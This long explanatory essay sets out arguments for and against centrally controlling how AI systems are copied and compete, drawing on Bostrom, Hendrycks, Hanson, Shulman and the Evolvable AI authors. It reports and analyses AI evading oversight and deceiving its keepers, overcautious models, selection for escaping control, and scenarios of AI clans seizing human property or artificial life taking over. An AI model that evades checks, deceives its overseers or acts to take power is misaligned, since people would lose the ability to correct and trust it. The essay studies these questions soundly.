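# Decentralist Objections to Suppressing Competition and Evolution Among AI Systems

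## The case for controlling how AI systems reproduce

Decentralists object to one proposal for keeping AI safe over the long term, in which a central authority or a coordinated group of states would suppress competition among AI systems by deciding which ones people may copy, alter and run. The proposal's supporters argue that AI systems left to compete will multiply at very different rates, that the best competitors will come to dominate, and that these may be indifferent to what humans value.

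In this debate, "reproduction" means that a person or program starts another copy of a model or builds a new model from an old one. Central control means that one body, or a binding coalition, has authority over that process. Advocates of limits favour coordinated restrictions on AI reproduction or competition, though not necessarily a world authority to enforce them. Decentralists prefer many independent developers, owners and AI systems to central control, for reasons that range from economics to moral philosophy.

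### How selection could act on AI

In selection, variants that are copied more often, whether by themselves or by others, become a larger share of a population. It occurs whenever the population's members differ (variation), copies resemble their originals (inheritance), and the differences affect how many copies each member leaves (unequal copying). Both genes and software can satisfy these conditions.

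AI systems vary because developers train them on different data, and because customers give the same model different instructions, tools and limits. They inherit traits because developers often build new models using an old one's weights (the numerical parameters that hold what it learned), code, training data or goals. A line of systems connected in this way is an AI lineage. Copying is unequal because people reuse the versions that perform well and drop the rest. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), an explainer for general readers, concludes that modern AI already meets all three conditions. This conclusion leaves open how strong the resulting selection is and who steers it.

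Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues built the three conditions into an experiment in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026). Populations of twenty agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, did arithmetic for pay over 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a task. When an agent went bankrupt, a reworded copy of a profitable agent's prompt replaced its own. In one market every answer earned 100 units and every wrong answer cost 500, and accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In the other market wrong answers cost nothing, but each token of output (a word or part of a word) cost one unit. The average agent there began by writing 309 tokens per task. At that rate it lost about 209 units a round and would go bankrupt by the fifth round, having started with 1,000. By the last round average output had fallen to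 160 tokens and accuracy to 10%. In eight of this market's ten runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder.

Nobody had asked the agents to do arithmetic badly, and they could not have been scheming, because they did not know the payment rule, received no feedback and had no memory. Accuracy collapsed because working a problem out at length improves the answer, and the payment rule penalised length. In a control population, where the researchers removed agents at random, accuracy drifted up to 67%, so the rewording alone does not explain the collapse. The experiment is small, and its designers chose two traits that they already knew to be linked. Its results also give some support to each side of the dispute, since the market that paid for accuracy produced accurate answers.

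A far smaller cost has the same effect if it lasts. Suppose two AI lineages start at equal size and differ in one respect: the first keeps a trait that people value, and as a result leaves 1% fewer copies per generation. After *n* generations the first lineage is 0.99ⁿ times the size of the second, and its share of the whole is

0.99ⁿ / (1 + 0.99ⁿ).

The share is about 27% after 100 generations and about 0.7% after 500. At 25 years per generation, humans take 12,500 years to go through 500 generations, while an AI lineage that releases a new version every day takes less than 17 months.

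The calculation assumes that the trait's disadvantage never changes, that the trait brings no hidden advantage, and that nobody intervenes. It also tracks each lineage's share of the total, not its absolute size. If the second lineage grows by 2% a generation, the first still grows by just under 1%. After 500 generations, the first is about 130 times its original size but makes up only 0.7% of the total. Whether that counts as a loss depends partly on values.

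### What competition could wear away

Value erosion is the gradual loss of things people care about because systems that sacrifice them compete better. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described two ways this could happen while wealth grew and technology advanced. Most of the actors in his scenarios are uploads, software copies of human minds that can duplicate themselves almost instantly.

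In the first scenario, uploads begin to buy mental skills instead of using their own. One specialised module does arithmetic more cheaply than they can, another handles language, and eventually a third manages their personal decisions. Uploads that insist on doing these things themselves gradually lose ground to more efficient ones. The economy could end up enormously productive but with no conscious beings left in it. In the second scenario, the workers remain conscious, but love, games, jokes and art disappear because uninterrupted drudgery pays better. Bostrom calls agents that keep their consciousness and their interests "eudaemonic".

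Bostrom argued that although evolution produced consciousness and play, the conditions that made them useful may not last. Modern affluence depends on people having fewer children than they could support and on children growing up slowly, which lets the economy grow faster than the population. Neither limit would apply to minds that copy themselves. Their numbers could double within days, and average income would fall towards subsistence, leaving nothing for activities that do not pay. Art and humour might survive as advertisements of fitness, like a peacock's tail, but he thought this unreliable because uploads need no courtship and could hire an auditor to certify their qualities at lower cost. He did not predict either scenario, but claimed that nobody has good grounds for confidence that evolution will keep producing good outcomes.

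Bostrom counted a shrinking share for eudaemonic agents as a disaster even if their numbers do not fall, because their competitors would consume resources that could have supported worthwhile lives. This judgment depends on giving great weight to lives that might have existed. Someone who cares mainly about how existing beings fare will find the lineage that grew 130-fold much less alarming.

Much of Bostrom's argument depends on uploads, which do not exist. The scenario in Dan Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) requires only companies that buy AI agents from competing suppliers. Hendrycks argued from two premises: that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. "Selfish" here describes conduct and does not imply an inner motive. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes an AI as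 selfish if it helps people build more intelligent but less interpretable successors, because humans then have less control over the successors' internal workings.

Hendrycks illustrated the mechanism with a hypothetical story. One company instructs its agent never to break the law, while a less scrupulous company tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has all the first agent's options and a few more, so on average it earns more, and other companies copy it. Oversight declines in the same way. After a year without a serious error, a company saves money by no longer checking its agent's work, and its rivals follow. Eventually AI agents design the next generation of agents, and human intentions no longer determine which variants exist. Hendrycks supposed that several AI generations could then pass within minutes. A conscientious developer does not solve the problem, because others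 will build less altruistic agents that outcompete the altruistic ones.

The story makes the first premise plausible wherever detection is weak. An agent that profits from breaking the law has an edge only while it escapes punishment. Hendrycks himself listed regulation among the remedies, along with better-designed motives, constraints on what agents may do and institutions that encourage cooperation. The argument depends more on the second premise, which requires that the mechanisms behind cooperation in nature, such as kinship and reciprocity, fail between AI systems and humans. Some evolutionary theorists dispute that they do.

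### Breeders, ecosystems and complete control

In April 2026 the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. Their argument centres on reproduction. The abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, distinguishes two settings in which AI could evolve. In breeder scenarios, humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction, as farmers do with cattle. In ecosystem scenarios, AI systems spread through an open environment where nobody selects which ones reproduce. *Evolvable AI* argues that ecosystems reliably produce cheating, parasitism and deception, even among very simple replicators.

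Some of the evidence for controlling how AI systems reproduce is decades old. *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, from The Brighter Side of News, recounts how the ecologist Tom Ray built a digital world called Tierra more than thirty years ago, in which small self-copying programs competed for memory and processor time. Ray gave the programs no goals, yet parasites appeared that skipped the resource-intensive part of copying and took what they needed from their neighbours. Hosts then evolved resistance, and new parasites evolved to exploit the first ones. None of this required intelligence. Researchers who favour controls draw the same lesson from the rabies virus, which has no intelligence but alters the behaviour of mammals, and conclude that evolving AI could become dangerous well before it matches human ability.

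Breeder scenarios, in which people control how AI systems reproduce, look safer. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), published in Quillette, the philosopher Maarten Boudry replied that the danger depends on which traits selection favours and on who decides which systems to copy. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry doubt that breeding AI would stay safe. Farmers bred cattle for milk and a calm temper, which do not help a cow escape, whereas developers breed AI for cognitive ability, which does help a system deceive its keepers. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) adds that breeders can judge a very complex system only by its outward behaviour, so their tests may miss rare catastrophic failures.

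*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, contains the most sweeping version of the argument. According to the release, any imperfect control over reproduction will select most strongly for the ability to escape control, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. The researchers' chief recommendation, it reports, is therefore that AI reproduction must stay under centralised human control "which needs to be absolute and complete".

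The paper's abstract proposes to "gate replication", treat model variants as genetic material, and reshape selection so that it no longer favors deception. The Brighter Side of News lists the specific measures. A human would have to approve any step by which an AI system deploys or hosts itself. Developers would keep records of where adapters (small add-on sets of parameters) and merged models came from, and reviewers would examine them. Regulators would license systems, which would be released in stages and routinely tested for deception. National regulators could run most of this while leaving many independent developers in business.

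Even these measures lack a trigger, according to Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter published in the same journal. Before a regulator can control replication, it needs a way to tell when a system has become evolvable. They proposed checking five properties:

- whether the system can create new instances of itself;
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist into later versions;
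- whether it has some means of varying them;
- whether rewards, markets or the evasion of controls select among the results;
- whether it has access to the outside world through browsers, cloud services or robots.

High-impact systems would then face fixed limits, among them no acquisition of cloud computing without a human and no unsupervised self-deployment.

The press release and the measures differ in substance as well as tone. If imperfect control mostly rewards evasion, a licensing scheme with ordinary rates of cheating would favour the lineages that evade it best, and the argument would require complete control. If licensing and audits would suffice, the argument from escape is weaker than the antibiotic comparison suggests. In their reply to Boudry, Müller and colleagues defended immediate regulation on precautionary grounds, arguing that when expert opinion includes the possible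 collapse of human society, governments should prepare for the worst outcome in that range. This principle is harder to apply when the remedy could also be catastrophic.

### How far control would have to reach

One of two remedies Bostrom examined for value erosion was to prevent non-eudaemonic variants from arising. Error-correcting codes could eliminate random copying mistakes, but new traits also come from learning, enhancement and combining old modules in new ways. To stop these too, a society would have to ban experimentation and stop changing, and he considered such a "fossilized world" undesirable in itself. Unwanted variants also exist already, since some people alive now would readily copy themselves and give up leisure if they could.

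Bostrom preferred to change the incentives. A government might tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds, so that these minds reproduce best in at least some niche. He did not trust a free market to produce this result unaided. Powerful competitors might steal property or influence the laws that protect it. The values of the original population might drift. And even if everyone wanted eudaemonic life to continue, each would have a reason to let others pay for it.

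But a country that adopts such taxes and subsidies gives up some output, and a rival that does not pulls ahead. The arithmetic of the two lineages then applies to countries. Bostrom concluded that only a singleton could control evolution. A singleton is a single decision-making body at the highest level that can prevent any challenge to its rule. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of leading powers, or even a shared moral code that secured its own enforcement. It could also be minimal, intervening only when some development threatened its basic rules. Bostrom acknowledged that creating a singleton might raise the risk of a permanent, global oppressive regime.

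Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, described the problem more neutrally and found more ways out of it. He defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen, though not necessarily a bad one. His historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farmland fed more people per acre, and larger populations tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming, although no one had decided that humanity should farm. Allan Dafoe, an AI governance researcher, coined the term "value erosion" for cases where such a process destroys much of humanity's potential.

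Assadi named three conditions, any of which could in principle prevent an evolutionary future. The first is a world government, which could use its monopoly on force to ban practices that are advantageous but unwanted. The second is strong multilateral coordination, in which independent parties hold each other to an agreement. For example, in the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited their licences, drew lots for numbered fishing spots, moved along one spot each day and policed the arrangement themselves. States did something similar when they restricted chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

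The third condition is a strong defensive advantage. The offence-defence balance is how much effort it takes to attack or seize resources compared with protecting them. If protection is easy enough, a community can ignore its competitors and keep customs that make it less competitive, as the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands did until ships could reach them.

From these conditions Assadi derived a lower bound:

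P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither).

If each of the three conditions has an even chance of arising once the earlier ones have failed, the probability of an evolutionary future is at least one in eight. Assadi did not endorse any particular figures. The bound holds only if an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three conditions fail, and it doesn't account for the chance that humanity dies out or loses power to AI first.

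The third condition matters most for decentralists because it is the only one that needs no authority over other people's AI systems. Bostrom partly anticipates it by arguing that secure borders would protect what a community already holds, but that faster-growing competitors would still take whatever nobody yet owns, which in his scenarios includes most of space. A decentralist who relies on defence must therefore either accept that others will decide how most of the universe is used or show that these competitors would not be so bad.

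Assadi was cautious about acting on his own analysis. If competition shapes history more than decisions do, a decision to stop competition will probably fail. He also pointed out that advanced AI might preserve a civilisation's values indefinitely, because software does not age, error correction protects it from corruption, and its owners can reset a system whose goals have drifted. Such a system would end value erosion, but it could also produce lock-in, a state in which one set of values or rulers becomes practically impossible to replace. Assadi warned that steps towards a world government raise the risk of global tyranny, and thought multilateral coordination might be more promising.

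Some decentralists argue that no authority could achieve central control. Others argue that an authority able to achieve it would be more dangerous than the competition it suppressed. A third objection is that such control would violate liberal and pluralist values even if it worked.

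## The economic case for competition among copied minds

For more than thirty years the economist Robin Hanson has argued that the winners of open competition among copied minds would not be so bad. He agrees with Bostrom about much of what such competition would do. Wages would fall to the cost of staying in existence, a few very productive workers would multiply, and values would change to suit these conditions. But he does not regard this as a disaster. A reader could accept all of Hanson's predictions and still reject his evaluation of the world they describe.

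### What free copying does to wages

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagined that engineers learn to scan a brain and simulate it piece by piece before anyone can write an equally intelligent program from scratch. Bostrom called this simulation an upload, and Hanson later called it an em, short for whole brain emulation. Anyone with the hardware can make more copies of it.

His example was an em who works as a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a second copy of her, and she has no strong feelings about having a copy for company. She agrees if she expects the copy to find its life worth living, which requires wages that cover a minimum standard of living plus repayments on the loan that bought its hardware. The copy needs no childhood or law school. While lawyers earn more than this minimum, she or another em who reasons like her will accept another offer, and each new lawyer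 lowers the wage a little. Even if many ems refuse, a few willing ones can supply as many lawyers as the market will take.

Some invented numbers show where this ends. Suppose a profession has 1,000 workers, all of them ems, who each earn $100,000 a year, and running a copy costs $5,000 a year. Suppose also that demand for their labour has an elasticity of −1, which means that employers always spend the same total on wages, here $100 million. If the wage halves, they hire twice as many workers. The first new copy earns $95,000 more than it costs, so copying continues until the wage equals the running cost, at

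$100,000,000 / $5,000 = 20,000 workers.

There are now twenty times as many workers, each earning bare running costs.

The original 1,000 lose $95,000 a year each, or $95 million in all. The 19,000 newcomers break even financially, so they gain only if a working life with nothing to spare is worth having. Employers still pay $100 million and get twenty times as much work. Economists measure this gain as the area beside the demand curve between the two wages, which comes to $100 million × ln 20, or about $300 million a year. Competition would pass much of it on to the employers' customers. Lenders profit while the wage is still falling, and makers of computer hardware find many new buyers. A human in the same profession does worst, because keeping a human body alive in a rich country costs far more than $5,000 a year.

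A government could take $95 million of the employers' gain, repay the original workers in full and leave about $205 million of the gain intact. Hanson similarly advised politicians to tax ems and their copies and compensate the losers rather than ban copying. He conceded that political systems often fail to make such bargains. He also noted that, if each copy counts as a person, the tax would take from the poor to benefit the relatively rich.

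The final wage would be $5,000 whatever the elasticity, though the profession would grow to 400,000 workers at −2 and to about 4,500 at −0.5. This result requires competition among the copiers. If one family of copies controlled the whole profession, it would collect $100 million however many of its members worked, and each extra copy would cost it $5,000, so it would make as few as it could. Hanson ruled this out by assuming that there are too many willing ems for them to conspire to keep wages high.

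### Growth, and who gets copied

The example holds the rest of the economy still. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, let everything change at once, using a standard growth model in which output *Y* depends on general technology *A*, labour *L*, computers *M* and all other capital *K*:

Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ.

The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. Labour is the sum of human workers and the machines that can replace them. As long as such machines are too expensive to build, cheaper computers raise human wages, because better-equipped workers produce more. Once the machines are cheap enough, investors keep building them until a machine's wage just covers its cost. After that, wages fall as computer prices fall.

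Let *a* be the growth rate of technology, *h* that of the human population, and *d* the rate at which computer prices fall. Steady growth is then

(a + αh + γd) / (1 − β − γ) before machines replace workers, and

(a + (α + γ)d) / (1 − β − α − γ) afterwards.

Hanson chose values he considered conservative: α = 0.25, β = 0.5, γ = 0.02, technology growing at 1% a year, population at 1.5%, and computer prices halving every two years, which makes *d* about 35%. The first formula gives growth of 4.3% a year and the second 45%, so the economy doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. Growth jumps because labour, which used to grow only as fast as the human population, can now expand as fast as cheaper computers allow.

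The number of machine minds grows faster still, so each earns less. If the running cost in the lawyers' example halved every two years, their $5,000 wage would fall to about $156 after a decade. Human wages would fall too, but human incomes could rise rapidly as long as humans kept a constant share of the capital. The exception is if customers insist on human service in some jobs. If those jobs keep a weight of 0.05 in production, human wages continue to rise with output and the economy doubles every 27 months.

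These results apply to any machine that can do a person's job, whether or not it was copied from a brain. In a version of the model where automation spreads job by job, machines could go from doing a quarter of job types to three quarters in four years, if the human advantage over them varies moderately from job to job. The model leaves out depreciation, construction delays and new kinds of jobs.

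Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes the resulting society in detail, and Scott Alexander, a blogger who admires Hanson, summarises it in *Book Review* (2016). Trillions of ems live in dense cities, and most are copies of a few exceptionally able people. An employer who needs a surgeon lets one em sleep well, starts a copy of it each morning and deletes the copy when it tires. Another em takes a holiday every day while a thousand copies of it work, so each copy remembers a life of leisure even though 99.9% of them are working. Today's factories could produce machines equal to their own in one to three months, and Hanson thought that with further innovation the economy might double every year, month, week or even day.

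Hanson expected the same process to select values. Few productive people today would work for subsistence wages, but ems who refused to would leave few copies. Lenders would speed up the selection by seeking out capable people with extreme or pliable values, who would be the most likely to repay. He expected selection to favour whatever brings a lineage the highest long-term return, so ems would not become as poor as possible or copy themselves for the love of it. They would keep the leisure that restores them for work, but lose "frills" that add nothing to productivity and the wish for children, who rarely repay their cost. The typical em would consider a short-lived copy's death no worse than forgetting a party after too many drinks.

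This is value erosion, described ten years before Bostrom's paper by someone who favoured letting it happen. The two men differ mainly in how they judge it.

Hanson claimed only modest accuracy for his forecasts. He expected his analysis to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his main assumptions hold, and at least 10% without assuming that they do. Fitch reports in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, an interview with Hanson, that he put the odds of a completely accurate forecast below one in a thousand. A critical review at Econlib (2016) granted that brain emulation would work but found that the reasoning "simply isn't very rigorous". Alexander objected to a habit of assuming that competition will produce efficient institutions. Hanson had cited the engineer John Watkins as a successful forecaster for his 1900 predictions about the twentieth century. Alexander judged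 only eight of the 28 predictions even roughly correct. One failed prediction was that English would drop the letters C, X and Q because they were inefficient.

Hanson also expected ems to arrive before human-level AI. He thought ems might take about a century and human-level AI at least four centuries. Alexander replied that engineers usually build a machine before they understand the biology it replaces, as they did with cars and aeroplanes. Progress in AI has supported Alexander's view, since models now do skilled work and no em exists. The wage and growth arguments also apply to AI, which is just as easy to copy, but Hanson's claims about how the workers experience their lives apply less well.

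### Clans of copies

Hanson's market contains many competing lineages. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, accepted Hanson's account of wages but argued that competition would favour a different kind of competitor, the superorganism. By this he meant a group of related ems who are each willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

Such a clan can save an em when it is working best, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour. An em that cared about its own survival would try to escape. A clan can also train thousands of copies by different methods, keep the best and delete the rest. Its members can trust one another without courts, because they all start with the same motives and none lasts long enough for those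 motives to change.

When everyone earns only enough to cover running costs, a small advantage decides who survives. A more productive clan can outbid self-interested ems for hardware, until they can no longer afford to exist. A country could forbid such clans, but a rival that allowed them might double its economy within weeks. Shulman also made a military argument. Suppose either of two powers could destroy the other with a first strike, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. That would be a catastrophe for self-interested individuals, but a clan could replace its lost members using the defeated power's hardware, so it would have much less reason to hold back.

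Shulman challenges a prediction that decentralists depend on, that many independent parties will survive competition. A clan could staff an army, a police force and a bureaucracy with copies of a single saved mind, with one official to watch every other resident. Rival clans could send joint inspection teams into each other's territory and regularly reset the inspectors so that they carried no secrets home. Treaties enforced this way might grow into a singleton. The clans would have a motive to create one, because continued competition would force them to make risky changes to their own minds. Shulman thought the same methods could protect a liberal constitution or make a tyranny permanent. He recommended choosing the first ems for their benevolence.

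Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that evolution and business have long rewarded coordination but have produced tight loyalty only on small scales. Cells in a body and colleagues in a firm share aims far more closely than members of a species or a nation do. He doubted that a large mind keeps its values in a separate file that a clan could hold constant while everything else adapts. Copies assigned to different tasks learn different things, and there may be no way to merge what they have learned, so a clan that keeps returning to one central version gives up innovation. Property, contracts and trade can also provide most of the gains Shulman described. For example, an em could agree before it is copied that its life will end when it can no longer pay for hardware. Hanson concluded that em organisations might be somewhat larger than today's, but he saw no reason for them to cover the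 world.

His evidence comes from bodies, families and firms, none of which can return its members to a saved state every evening. His point about innovation is harder to answer, because a clan that resets its lawyers daily keeps their loyalty but loses whatever they learned that day. Shulman proposes taking a new snapshot after each useful lesson, but that also saves any change in values that came with it. How large clans grow therefore depends on how much learning on the job improves the work. Current AI systems are closer to what Shulman describes than any human workforce is, since a developer can run a very large number of copies from a single set of weights, although users then give them different instructions.

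In the lawyers' example, a clan that controlled the whole profession would stop copying early, as Shulman expected of clans that profit from their own improvements, and employers would never gain the $300 million. The cheap labour Hanson promises depends on rival clans as much as on free copying.

### Whether the copies would have good lives

Hanson's first reason for judging this future favourably is consent. An em that accepts many poor copies instead of one rich one makes a choice like that of parents who give up money and leisure to have children. He also argues that poverty would hurt less than it does now, because nobody in a virtual home goes hungry or lives with dirt, and most ems would descend from people who enjoy hard work. He asks readers who dislike this future to look at it first as its typical residents would, and to listen to their criticisms of our era.

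Alexander made two separate objections. In one, he accepted the predictions but rejected the evaluation. He argued that low crime, enough food and full employment also describe *Brave New World*, and that people care about more than material security. He granted that, on utilitarian grounds, it is hard to argue against a world whose inhabitants are happy working eighteen hours a day, but he was still prepared to defend his own values, which he admitted are provincial and arbitrary. Evidence about how ems feel cannot refute this objection, which is about what they have lost.

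Alexander also objects to the prediction that ems will remain recognisably human. Hanson suggested that ems might alter their own minds to suppress their sexuality, perhaps with an on-off switch, because sex takes time and attention. He thought it possible that many of the most productive ems would accept such changes. Alexander thought stimulants would follow, because software can act on one region of a brain without harming a body, and then wireheading, the direct stimulation of the brain's reward centres, which *The Age of Em* never mentions. A boss who controlled the switch to a worker's reward centre would have more power than a slave owner. Hanson expected little slavery because he thought free workers produce more, but that reasoning doesn't rule out a technique that makes workers produce more.

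In 1994 Hanson considered whether investors might use something like drugs, or even torture, to reshape ems, rerunning each experiment from the same starting point. He hoped that ordinary human variety would make this unnecessary, but his economics gives little reason to expect that. If a modification raises output by even a few percent, modified lineages can outbid the rest for hardware, just as Shulman's clans do. An em's contentment is then very weak evidence that its life is going well, because its employer has set it.

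Alexander called the end point of this process the "Ascended Economy". He imagined a maker of car batteries that replaces its staff with robots, then its inventor and chief executive with algorithms. Eventually its shareholders are automated banks, and its customers are trucks that carry materials to other automated companies. Each step raises profits, but the result is an enormous economy in which nobody wants anything. Bostrom called such a society "a Disneyland with no children" in a passage that Raemon (2022) placed at the head of the essay collection *Takeoff & Takeover*.

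This objection undermines the whole evaluation, because a life can be worth living only if someone is living it. Hanson's early argument on the point was weak. He said that an em must act as if it feels, so many people will believe that it does. For an em the belief is at least reasonable, since the program reproduces a brain that had feelings. An AI model trained on text does not reproduce a brain, and nobody asked a person for consent before copying it. Hanson's broader view would extend to such models. *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, by Hanania, introduces an interview in which Hanson explains why he thinks his host's computer has subjective experiences. If he is right, every computerised economy would contain beings with experiences, though they might still be miserable.

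Hanson has cited the history of animal life against the general fear that competition destroys whatever people value. Animals with brains have competed for at least half a billion years, and he judges that on average their lives were worth living. This history cannot settle the matter if, as Bostrom feared, the conditions behind it are ending.

Alexander's conclusion was milder than his argument. He thought people might live well in enclaves, supported by their investments, while the Ascended Economy carried on around them. He considered this worse than a future under a benevolent AI but much better than humanity had any right to expect.

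### Whether law would protect the people left behind

Those enclaves exist only if humans keep their property. Hanson predicts that they will, and that ordinary people will become extremely rich as their savings double along with the economy. Ems would hesitate to support confiscating human property because their own might be taken later. Retired ems, who run slowly and live on their savings, would share humans' interests and have some political influence.

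In 1994 he compared ems to short people. Short people could kill all the tall people and take their property, but they don't, because they know that blond people might be next and because some of their best friends are tall. Revolts are more common between groups that live apart. He therefore wanted ems to live, work and lend within the same institutions as everyone else, and opposed banishing them to space or treating them as property. In a footnote, he extended this advice to any AI capable of wanting to revolt, an early version of the case for giving AI systems legal rights.

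The comparison between ems and short people weakens because tall people do useful work, whereas humans in the em economy contribute only capital, which ems could take without losing anything else. The fear of losing their own property next also deters only those who cannot agree on where to stop, and Shulman's clans, with their joint inspection teams, might agree to take human property and nothing more. The law would also have to hold for a long time, since Hanson expected the age of em to last a year or two by human clocks but thousands of years as ems experience them.

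Hanson had written that biological humans would "do fine" as long as each AI venture was only a small part of the world. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (2023) replies that this assumes people survive the arrival of superhuman AI, which its author doubts. Hanson does argue for survival in his interview with Hanania. He said that a single AI could ignore everyone else's interests only if it had no equals, whereas any one of a million similar AIs would have to avoid provoking the others. He also argued that one system outgrowing all the rest before anyone reacted would be unlike anything in economic history. He put the probability of a fast AI takeoff that ends the world at less than 1%.

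Even so, Hanania reports that Hanson expects artificial life to eventually conquer the Earth, and its rulers are unlikely to resemble present humans much. Hanson's confidence is about how quickly and violently the replacement will happen, so he needs a different argument for accepting the replacement itself.

### AIs as descendants

Every generation so far has given way to one with different values. In a 2012 comment on "Intelligence Explosion", a paper by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute, Hanson argued that fear of AI is a case of this old conflict between generations. As change speeds up, people live to see descendants who are more powerful than they are and whose values they dislike. Parents have always tried to pass on their values, with modest success. Hanson called those who want to halt progress until they can fix the values of AI "value totalitarians".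 He was wary of the power they would need, but still thought their approach deserved consideration.

*AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), Hanson's article for Quillette, goes further and calls AIs literal descendants. He defines a person's "genes" as whatever shapes the behaviour of that person and their descendants, and argues that most of these have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. He says developers are now giving AI systems a taste for laughter, friendship, music, law and liberty, which those systems will pass on when they build others. In his view, fighting them would be an evolutionary mistake, because natural selection favours those who favour their descendants, even strange ones. He compares the fear of AI to banning people from leaving Earth for fear that those in space will one day outnumber those at home.

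The evolutionary argument can at most discredit an instinct. Fearing AI because of what it might destroy does not require a justification from natural selection. The forum post that reprinted the 2012 comment also points out that calling a computer virus our child would not oblige us to indulge it. The comparison depends on whether AI systems resemble children in the relevant ways, which developers partly decide. If designing an AI to be friendly counts as brainwashing, so does designing it to be unfriendly, since someone chooses the design in both cases. A commenter on the post added that earlier generations rarely had both the power and the wish to exterminate their parents.

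Calling AI systems descendants because of where their values came from is also in tension with Hanson's own economics, since his wage argument implies that they may not keep those values. In 1994 he expected selection among ems, which begin as complete human minds, to remove every pleasure that gave no competitive advantage. If that forecast is right, AI systems that start with a love of music will keep it only where it helps them compete.

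Hanson has lately become more worried about human culture than about AI. On The Trajectory, a podcast about what kinds of minds should succeed humanity, he warns that civilisation is losing its ability to adapt and will probably collapse and give way to something more adaptive. If he is right, keeping AI from competing would not preserve present values, because they are already drifting.

In *This Time Is Always Different* (2026), he applies all this to proposals to pause AI development. People who expected disaster have often blocked a big change in some region, and those regions have on average done badly. Each change seemed unprecedented at the time, so he wants concrete reasons to think AI is unusually dangerous. He argues that AIs are learning human ideals from human texts, including some respect for ancestors, so we should expect them to disagree with us and to win, but not to kill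 us. He would insure people against losing their jobs and use legal liability to discourage the worst outcomes. He is more afraid of a committee with the power to enforce a global pause, and he doubts that it would learn much during the pause.

Hanson relies on a record of regional bans, whose harm is visible because neighbours went ahead and prospered. That record cannot include a change that killed everyone, since nobody would be left to record it. It does support the narrower conclusion that a country usually ends up worse off if it blocks a useful technology alone. Hanson applied this lesson to ems in 1994, writing that without a world government or strong agreements between states, a ban would only delay them until some other country made them. By then hardware would be cheaper, so the change would come more suddenly, and the first few people copied would take a larger share of the work.

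## Evolutionary theory on whether markets breed selfish AI

Hanson thinks competition will reshape what AI systems value, and he advises people to accept this. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich dispute the forecast in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025). They agree with Hendrycks that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection, but they deny that selection by engineers and customers produces the ruthlessness that selection produces in the wild. If they are right, a competitive AI market does not need a world authority to stop it from breeding dangerous systems, as long as people keep deciding which systems to copy.

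### More and less Darwinian processes

Hendrycks took his three conditions (variation, inheritance and unequal copying) from the biologist Richard Lewontin. A population can meet all three and still evolve very differently from animals. Boudry and Friederich explain how with a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who in 2009 proposed placing evolving populations in a "Darwinian space". Its dimensions measure how closely a process resembles textbook natural selection. They include how faithfully copies match their originals, how much success depends on an individual's own traits rather than luck, and whether small changes in a trait make small differences to success or sudden large ones. Strong empires grow and weak ones vanish, but empires have no clear offspring, so they are a marginal case. Most computer viruses are also marginal because they copy themselves without mutating.

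AI development differs from textbook natural selection. Animals inherit almost everything from their parents, but AI developers borrow freely from rivals' products, which mixes the lines of descent and weakens selection. Engineers can also redesign a system from scratch, while genetic mutations are mostly small. The most important difference for the argument is that people have foresight and aims of their own, so they choose which changes to try and, more importantly, which results to keep. Even when mutations are random, a breeder can steer the outcome just by choosing what to keep.

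Boudry and Friederich mainly object that Hendrycks changes definitions partway through his argument. To show that AI undergoes natural selection, he uses Lewontin's minimal definition, which deliberate breeding also satisfies. He then predicts selfishness from the record of *blind* selection, in which nobody chooses. In an appendix, Hendrycks sets aside the distinction between blind selection and breeding because it has little theoretical importance in biology. The distinction doesn't affect whether AI meets the definition, but it does matter for predicting how AI will behave.

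### What domestication can and cannot explain

The usual biological test of domestication is whether humans control an animal's reproduction. Dog breeders have selected as harshly as nature does, killing dogs that attack people or refusing to breed from them, and most dogs are friendly as a result. Some breeders wanted fighting dogs and got them. Current AI is domesticated by this test, because OpenAI decided to build and release GPT-5, rather than GPT-4 producing it by competing in the wild. *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry, 2025), a popular version of the argument, adds that companies rush to retrain chatbots that behave dangerously, and that some models have become so cautious that customers complain they are boring.

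Boudry also thinks AI developers could go further than animal breeders have. Thousands of years of breeding have not removed the instinct for self-preservation from cattle, which still kick when distressed, but he sees no need for AI systems to have any of it. However, language models also have something like a wild ancestry, because developers train them on the writing of humans, who are products of evolution. Boudry himself attributes the deceptive text that models sometimes produce to this training data.

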